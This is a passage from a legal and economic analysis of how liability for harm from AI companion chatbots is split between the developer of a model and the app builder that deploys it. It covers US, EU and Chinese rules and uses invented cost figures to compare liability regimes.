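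Barnes & Thornburg's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems* notes that the bill would apply to harm that occurred before enactment if the plaintiff sued afterwards, and would give plaintiffs four years to sue. The law firm expects objections about fairness and due process. A developer that relied on the older component rule when setting its prices would have a reasonable complaint.

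### Other federal proposals

The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks. As introduced, those duties fall on anyone who owns, operates or otherwise makes available a chatbot, a definition similar to those in state laws. Its criminal provisions also apply to people who design or develop a chatbot while knowing of, or recklessly disregarding, certain dangers, such as that it encourages suicide. A model developer would therefore have to consider those provisions even if it never dealt with the public.

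In September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a broader bill that would impose a duty of care on AI firms and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Two weeks later the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). The bill's effect on B's users would depend mainly on how far the override extended and whether injured people could sue. They would have less legal protection than they have now if the law removed the states' operator duties and let only the government enforce the new duty of care.

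A House Democrat has drafted legislation to make it easier to sue AI developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Because there is no federal statute, the states' definitions still matter most in the United States.

### The European Union

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, settles several questions that American courts are still debating. Under the directive, software is a product, even when people use it over the internet, and according to the preamble, the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date. The 1985 directive still governs products placed on the market earlier, so a claim over an old version of a chatbot could lead to a dispute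 over which rules apply.

Compensation covers "medically recognised damage to psychological health". The user's hospital stay would probably produce the necessary diagnosis, but someone who had merely become lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot would have trouble qualifying. Each country's law determines whether compensation covers suffering in addition to costs and lost income.

#### Components and modifications

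The maker of a finished product is liable for its defects, including those that come from a component. The maker of a defective component is also liable if it agreed to the component's integration and the component made the product defective. M agreed when it signed B up, so the user could sue both firms over the affection that began in M's training.

M has a defence to the claim over the farewell. A component maker is not liable if the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product or to instructions from that product's maker. The expert's replay strongly supports this defence, because the pleas nearly stopped without B's instruction. The outcome resembles the one under the American component rule, but the user would not have to argue over whether M "substantially participated" in B's design.

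A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then supplies it, counts as the manufacturer. Where no safety rule sets the threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's risk assessment did not foresee, and changes or increases the danger. Changes the maker authorises count as within its control. If B fine-tuned the model through M's service, M would therefore find it hard to argue that the change was outside its control. An app builder that retrained an open-weight copy without the developer's involvement would be more likely to replace the developer as the manufacturer.

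The directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. An app builder that puts a model released this way into a paid app is liable for the model's defects, and the user has no claim under the directive against the model's publisher.

#### Several liable firms

When more than one firm is liable for the same damage, the injured person can recover all of it from any of them. On the earlier figures, if the court reduced the award by 10% for the user's own fault, M could have to pay the full $1.8 million, even though B bore twice as much of the blame. M could then seek reimbursement from B under national law. A firm that integrates another company's software into its product can agree by contract not to seek reimbursement from the software's maker, provided the maker was a micro or small enterprise when it supplied the software. Such a contract would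 protect a start-up that sold a model to a large toy company, but not a large developer that sold one to B.

No contract can reduce what the firms owe the injured person, but B's indemnity could still decide which firm ultimately bears the cost. The directive also lets a court order a firm to disclose relevant evidence once the claim is plausible, and requires the court to presume that the product was defective if the firm refuses. M would therefore take a risk by deleting the version of the model that the user had talked to.

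#### The AI Act's rule on downstream firms

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems but gives injured people no right to damages. Its best-known rule for reassigning the provider's role applies only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A downstream firm becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider then loses that role for the system but must normally cooperate with the new provider and share information.

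Companionship is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so B would not usually trigger that rule. But B is already the system's provider, because a firm that builds an AI system on someone else's model and sells it under its own name counts as one. M remains the provider of the model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Training on several thousand affectionate dialogues would use far less.

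The Act requires M to give firms like B documentation that lets them understand the model's capabilities and limitations, although some open-source models are exempt. If M knew that its model grew more affectionate in long conversations, it would be hard to defend omitting this from the documentation. The Act also bans AI systems that use manipulative techniques to impair people's decisions in ways that cause significant harm. A regulator might apply that ban to B's farewell, but would have to show more than the extra minute or so that De Freitas and colleagues measured.

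### China

China's 2023 rules on generative AI count a firm that supplies the service through an API as a service provider. If M served the Chinese public this way, the rules would apply to it even if another firm ran the app. In most American states, by contrast, a firm that only supplies the model for another firm's app is usually not covered by the statute.

The country's internet regulator published separate draft rules for human-like interactive AI in December 2025. They would forbid providers from designing services to replace users' social contact or induce addiction. They would also require a reminder after two hours of continuous use and require companion services to let users leave without obstruction. Unlike the American bans, the rule on leaving would protect adults as well as minors, so B's farewell would break it whatever the user's age. The draft puts these duties on whoever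 provides the service, and users would depend on a regulator to enforce them.

### The example app under each law

The table covers a case in which M rents its standard model to B and the user is 19 and lives where the law applies.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | B's position | M's position | What the user can claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force | Operator | Probably not covered | Damages from B, if a missing protocol contributed |
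| California Adam's Law | Most duties start July 2027 | Operator | Probably not covered | Nothing, as an adult |
| New York, 2025 law | In force | Operator | Arguable, because it runs the model | Nothing directly |
| New York, 2026 law | Starts January 2027 | Operator, in breach if it did not check ages | Probably not covered | Nothing directly; the attorney general may seek damages |
| Washington HB 2225 | Starts January 2027 | Operator | Probably not covered | Subscription fees, if B broke a rule that protects adults |
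| AI LEAD Act | Bill | Developer of the app, on the better reading | Developer of the model | Damages from both |
| GUARD Act | Bill | Covered | Covered by some criminal provisions | Little, as an adult |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products from after 9 December 2026 | Manufacturer | Component manufacturer | Full damages from either, if both are liable |
| EU AI Act | Partly in force | Provider of the app | Provider of the model | No damages |

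If the user were 17, then starting in July 2027 Adam's Law would let them sue B for actual damages. They would still have no clear claim against M under any of the state laws, and B would have no money. None of the three states' companion laws requires an operator to carry insurance or makes the model's supplier liable for damages that an operator cannot pay.

Under the AI LEAD Act, if the developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the deployer can be liable in the developer's place and may then seek reimbursement. This rule would help someone hurt by a large company's app that ran on a failed start-up's model. It would not help the user in the example, where M is solvent and B is not, so the user would have to prove that M's own design caused the injury.

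The state laws do not prevent that under ordinary tort law. California's two statutes expressly preserve duties and remedies under other laws, so B could not argue that meeting its duties as an operator excuses a defective design. M cannot use the statutes as a defense either, because falling outside the definition of an operator means only that it has no duties under them.

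## Should the developer, the app builder or both be liable?

Most of the new state chatbot laws bind only operators, which in effect puts the responsibility on the app builder. Tort law has not settled on either firm. A judge or legislator who has to choose needs to know which firm could have prevented the harm more cheaply, and how both will behave once they know who pays.

### The case for the app builder

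Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argued in 2024 that only "specific implementations of technologies designed to meet particular customer needs" should create liability, not the underlying models. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Ng and calls this kind of exemption indefensible, but there are good reasons for it in the example. B decided to sell romance, wrote the persona and the plea, and could see one customer's sessions grow from minutes to hours. The same messages passed through M's servers, but they were mixed with traffic from thousands of other apps.

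Developers usually argue that they are too far removed from the harm to be liable. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) points out that the developer of a narrow system usually knows its final use and often builds it together with the customer, while the developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee many of the uses. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that gives a university a copy of its model, which the university carelessly fine-tunes to diagnose rare diseases. Ramakrishnan thinks no court would make the developer pay for a wrong diagnosis unless the developer had reason to expect carelessness. Unpredictable uses are also hard to insure against, a reason the California Supreme Court gave in *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012) when it refused to make manufacturers of Navy valves and pumps liable for asbestos parts that other companies had supplied.

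This argument helps M avoid liability when customers hide what they are doing, but it helps less with B, which described its business when it signed up.

The exemption would also keep models available to small firms. An app builder with $300,000 can't train its own model. If developers had to pay for their customers' mistakes, they would have reason to serve only companies rich enough to reimburse them. Goldman raises a similar concern on the Technology & Marketing Law Blog, that developers would stop letting outsiders build on their models. Publishers of open-weight models charge nothing, so they can't raise prices to cover the risk and might stop publishing.

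MacCarthy (2025) argues in *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots* that the firm providing a chatbot should be liable whenever a human who gave the same advice would be. This test works well for a chatbot that acts as a doctor or therapist, but badly for B. The law rarely holds anyone liable for begging a lover to stay, and many American states abolished claims over broken romantic promises during the twentieth century. A therapist who begged a patient to stay, however, could face a malpractice claim, so the result depends on which human the court compares the chatbot to.

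The main difficulty for a rule that holds only the app builder liable is the flattery and declarations of love, which B got without fully choosing them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) makes the general point that recording a downstream company as the owner of a system does not make it responsible for layers it can't control. Tschider argues that contracts and gaps in tort law already distance AI makers from the harm their products cause. Exempting M would increase that distance and leave it with no legal reason to address its model's expressions of affection.

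### The case for the developer

*Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) starts from *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916). Until then, someone hurt by a car could usually sue its maker only if they had bought it from the maker. New York's highest court let a driver who had bought his car from a dealer sue Buick after a wheel collapsed. The user has never dealt with M either, so the case supports a claim against M. It supports a claim against B just as well, because another company had made the wheel, and the court held Buick responsible for checking the car it had assembled.

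M has practical advantages too. It can fix a fault for every app that rents the model by correcting it once in training. It can also compare the model's behaviour across all those apps, while B sees only its own app, and it has money to pay damages. The law professor Gabriel Weil goes further than Sharkey and argues for strict liability for advanced AI, though mainly with catastrophic accidents in mind.

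Sharkey's modern example is *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that makers of Navy equipment could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that others added later. Sharkey reads the case to mean that a maker can be liable for a danger someone else introduces, if it had reason to expect it. By analogy, M would be the equipment maker and B's plea would be the asbestos. But the court was applying maritime law, and its rule covered equipment that required the added part, whereas M's model works without an instruction to plead. The California court in *O'Neil* had reached the opposite result on similar facts.

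If only the developer were liable, B could also keep the plea without paying anything. Few people defend that result, so the serious case for developer liability is that the developer should pay first and then recover what it can from the app builder.

### Finding the cheapest precaution

Sharkey suggests that courts stop arguing over whether AI is a product or a service and look for the "cheapest cost avoider". The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). If the law puts the loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, that party will take care whenever care costs less than the harm. One ruling Sharkey cites in support, the Florida decision on Lyft's app, points to the app builder, because the court reasoned that Lyft was best placed to control the app's risks.

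In the example, who should be liable depends on the feature. B can delete the plea for $0.4 million a year, while M could stop it only by reading its customers' prompts or training the model to refuse them. M can reduce the affection with a $1 million companion setting, while B would have to filter every reply, and every other companion app on M's model would have to build the same filter. Each firm is therefore the cheapest cost avoider for half of the harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), drawing on the economist Steven Shavell, argues that if several parties can each reduce the harm, a rule that makes only some of them liable gives the others an incentive to spend too little on prevention.

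The table uses the invented annual figures for B's app. It assumes that both firms can pay, that they make no deal with each other, and that B's only gain from keeping the plea is avoiding the $0.4 million cost of removing it.

| Who is liable | What the firms do | Cost of precautions | Harm that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nothing | None | $3 million | $3 million |
| B only | B deletes the plea | $0.4 million | $1.5 million | $1.9 million |
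| M only | M turns on the companion setting | $1 million | $1.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Each for its own feature | Both | $1.4 million | None | $1.4 million |

#### Bargaining between the firms

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that when parties can bargain freely, it matters less which of them the law holds liable. If B alone were liable, it could pay M $1.2 million to provide the setting. B would avoid $1.5 million of harm, M would make $0.2 million on the deal, and the total would fall to $1.4 million.

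B is unlikely to make that deal, because it has only $300,000, M sells on standard terms, and B can't ask for protection against a tendency it has never heard of. Calabresi and Douglas Melamed suggested in 1972 that when it is unclear who the cheapest cost avoider is, the loss should fall on the party that can most cheaply get the other to act. This is the best economic argument for making the developer pay first, because M already has a contract with every app builder and can make deleting a plea a condition of access.

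However, M first has to find the plea. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of bias in system prompts, notes that each organisation in the chain can add its own prompt, often without the others knowing. M could read B's prompt because it hosts the model, but a developer that publishes its weights can neither read the prompt nor enforce a condition.

#### Precautions from two firms

Making both firms liable is not enough to make both act. Suppose courts always split the cost of the harm two to one between B and M, whatever each had done. M's setting would prevent $1.5 million of harm, but M would save only a third of that, $500,000, so it would not spend $1 million on the setting.

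A rule based on fault avoids this problem if a firm owes nothing once it has taken every precaution worth its cost. B would then owe at least $1.5 million if it kept the plea, so it spends the $0.4 million instead. If M didn't build the setting, it would be the only firm at fault and would owe the whole $1.5 million for the harm from the affection, so it builds the setting.

The reasoning weakens if B keeps the plea because B is judgment-proof. If a court charged M a third of the entire $3 million, M would owe $1 million, exactly the cost of the setting, and might as well pay the damages. If the court instead traced the affection to M and charged M for all the harm the affection caused, M's incentive would stay at $1.5 million whatever B did.

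### How a weak rule on one firm can backfire

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models how a general-purpose developer and a firm that adapts its model, the specialist, respond to safety rules. The developer first chooses a level of safety, which the specialist can raise but not lower. Revenue rises with the final level, and the firms share it in a proportion they agree on beforehand. Each additional bit of safety costs more than the last. A regulator can set a minimum level for either firm or both. If either firm withdraws, both get nothing.

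With their simplest numbers and revenue shared equally, each firm adds 0.25 units of safety when there is no regulation. The product reaches 0.5, and each firm makes a profit of 0.1875. Suppose the regulator then requires the specialist to reach 0.49 and asks nothing of the developer. The developer can cut its contribution to zero because the specialist must fill the gap. The specialist does so, since a profit of 0.005 is better than none. Safety falls to 0.49, and the developer's profit rises to 0.245.

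Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this one-dimensional version of the game, some minimum just below the unregulated level always lowers safety, as long as each firm gets some of the revenue. The range of harmful minimums is wider when the developer takes a larger share. A minimum at or above the unregulated level can't lower safety. Minimums of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist double safety and raise each firm's profit to 0.25. The firms could not have agreed on this by themselves, because the specialist would have cut back after the developer had spent its money.

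State chatbot laws look something like the harmful case, because they impose modest duties on operators and usually none on the model's developer. A developer might decide that operators' protocols make its own safety training less necessary.

The model fits companion apps imperfectly, though. It assumes that customers pay more for a safer product. If attachment brings in the money, both firms may have spent little on safety to begin with, and a weak rule would not reduce that spending much. The model also covers minimum standards but not damages, which a firm can still owe for harm it causes after meeting the minimum. Laws that leave ordinary tort claims alone, as California's do, are therefore less likely to backfire than a law that made compliance a complete defence.

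### A legal theory that reaches both firms

Under negligence law, each firm is already liable for its own careless choices. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main rule for foundation models, the general-purpose models that firms like M train, against the many scholars who prefer stricter rules. Negligence covers conduct that product law may miss because nothing is sold, such as publishing a model's weights for free. It also takes account of benefits to people outside the lawsuit, which strict liability tends to leave out.

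Ordinary negligence law has a gap that matters for relational harm, because it allows a claim for purely emotional injury only in narrow circumstances. The firms might therefore owe nothing for eight months of isolation if the user had never self-harmed. Ramakrishnan would have courts create a duty to take care not to release a model that does things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. If a model clearly malfunctions, for instance by encouraging a minor to commit suicide, the plaintiff should be able to reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness.

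Both proposals suit that case better than slow dependence. Pleading with someone to stay is not a crime, and it is hard to call the plea a malfunction when M's model was following B's instruction. Ramakrishnan's alternative, a duty based on clear safety expectations, would help the user more. Even then, the firms would say that people who subscribe to a romantic chatbot expect romance.

Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023), Peter Henderson's summary of research with several co-authors, gives reasons to doubt that either firm could be held liable. The First Amendment may protect the output, a plaintiff may be unable to prove that the developer knew of the particular harm, and a customer's elaborate prompts or fine-tuning may break the causal link to the developer. Henderson's main scenario was a terrorist group that uses a chatbot to find recruits,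 so the harm came from a stranger who had got around the safeguards. Here, B used the model for its declared purpose, and the model already showed much of the affection before B wrote its prompt. M would therefore find it harder to argue that the causal link was broken, but the First Amendment might still protect both firms.

A court could apply different theories of liability to the two firms, such as product liability to B's finished app and negligence to M's model. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, argue that treating all AI as a product, or all of it as a service, will usually be unworkable, and that the rule should vary with the application and the type of harm.

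### The answers under the four supply arrangements

| Arrangement | App builder only | Developer first | Each for what it controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated firm | The one firm pays | The one firm pays | The one firm pays |
| Spun-out firm with a larger backer | The backer escapes | The backer pays only if it counts as the developer | The backer pays for its own work on the model or app |
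| Model rented through an API | M has no reason to fix its model | M must police its customers | M pays for the affection, B for the plea |
| Open-weight model | The firm that runs the app pays | The publisher pays for apps it may not know about | The publisher pays for the model as released, the builder for its changes |

Character Technologies, a spun-out firm, was itself the developer, and it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. This weakens the argument that developers have the money to pay.

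A developer can no longer monitor or correct a model after publishing its weights. If liability depended only on current control, a developer could reduce its liability by publishing a model it knew to be risky. A court can avoid this by considering what the developer controlled on the day of release, including the training and the decision to publish. A jury should also consider how open weights benefit independent researchers.

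### Liability by control over the feature

Several proposals would hold each firm liable for the parts it controlled. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) would allocate responsibility by each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. Under the scheme in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026), a customer that removes the safeguards from a rented model takes on more liability and the developer less. This rule produces the lowest total in the table.

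The main objection is the difficulty of proof. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, partly because companies don't fully disclose how they manage risk. The firms themselves may not know which choices caused a harm. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes earlier work by Cobbe and colleagues on the "accountability horizon", the point in a supply chain beyond which a firm can't see what others are doing. Asking whether the harm was foreseeable does not solve this. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that foreseeability in general terms can show that someone owed a duty of care, but not how to divide the fault.

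*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* proposes a rule based on Superfund, the American law on cleaning up toxic waste, that would make each firm prove that its share is smaller than claimed. Courts applying Superfund often make each polluter liable for the entire clean-up unless it can show a reasonable way to divide the harm. Under a similar rule, M and B would have to pay for the expert's replay. M would use it to show that the pleas fell from 80 to 5 without B's instruction, and B would use it to show that 35 declarations of love remained without its persona.

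Shifting the burden helps the user but could be hard on an app builder that can't afford an expert or get access to the model. A court could reduce that unfairness by making M provide the old version of its model for the test. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) presents a method that may also help, by estimating how much each stage of training contributed to a model's behaviour. It would be most useful when an app builder has fine-tuned an open-weight model, because each firm's work is then a separate stage.

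### A safe harbour for developers that test and disclose

A safe harbour protects a firm from liability if it meets stated conditions. The argument for one is Ramakrishnan's concern that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, since their findings can become evidence against them. For example, M's testers noticed the growing affection, and their notes are among the user's best evidence, so a developer that had never tested long conversations would be harder to sue.

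Sharkey expects liability to have the opposite effect, as it does with medicines, where the threat of lawsuits gives manufacturers a reason to keep looking for dangers after approval. Which effect is stronger probably depends on what a firm can do about the problems it finds. If M can fix a problem for $1 million and avoid $1.5 million in damages, it gains from finding it, but if the only fix is a $5 million retraining, M may prefer not to know about the problem.

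Suppose, then, that M would be immune if it tested long conversations with companion personas and gave its customers the results. The main objection is that disclosure does not fix the fault. MacCarthy compares this to a carmaker that announces its brakes sometimes fail and advises drivers not to rely on them. Full immunity would leave $1.5 million of harm that a $1 million setting could prevent, and users could sue only B. Requiring the setting as well would solve this, but a developer that did all that would probably pass the risk-utility test anyway, so the safe harbour would mainly give it certainty in advance.

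A narrower version would protect a developer that shared its results from punitive damages but leave the user's right to compensation unchanged. M would have had a reason to write to B. Ramakrishnan goes further and wants regulators or neutral experts to check developers' testing before harm occurs, which would not depend on developers choosing to share bad results.

### Backup liability when the app builder cannot pay

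Under backup liability, M would pay its own share of the damages and would cover B's share only if B could not. On the earlier figures, M would owe the user $600,000 if B could pay its share and $1.8 million if B could pay nothing. The AI LEAD Act would do the reverse, making the deployer liable in place of an absent developer.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, supports joint and several liability for generative AI, partly because it would give companies of every size more reason to invest in safety and insurance. The study also found that jurors were unlikely to invent fault in a rich company that had taken care, which is one worry about a rule that lets victims collect from any defendant at fault. It concerned companies that deploy AI, so it is only indirect evidence about how jurors would treat a developer that supplies the model to such a company.

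Backup liability would also give M a reason to make its customers buy insurance, since M wouldn't have to pay for harm that B's insurer covered. An insurer covering all the harm B's app causes would have to charge about $3 per user a year, half of it because of the plea. Deleting the plea would cost B 40 cents per user and save it $1.50 in premiums, before counting any subscriptions the plea keeps. The premium would therefore give B a reason to delete the plea even if B had no assets to lose in a judgment.

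The main objection is that M could have to pay for a customer's misconduct even if its own model was sound, contrary to the long-standing component rule. M might respond by dropping small customers, which also worries defenders of an app-builder-only rule. Legislators could limit these problems by applying backup liability only if M hosts the model and knows it powers a companion app, and by capping it at the amount of insurance M should have required. B could still avoid the insurance requirement by running an open-weight model, because the publisher would have no contract with B through which to demand a policy. To close that gap, a law would have to require insurance for every companion app, whichever model it runs.
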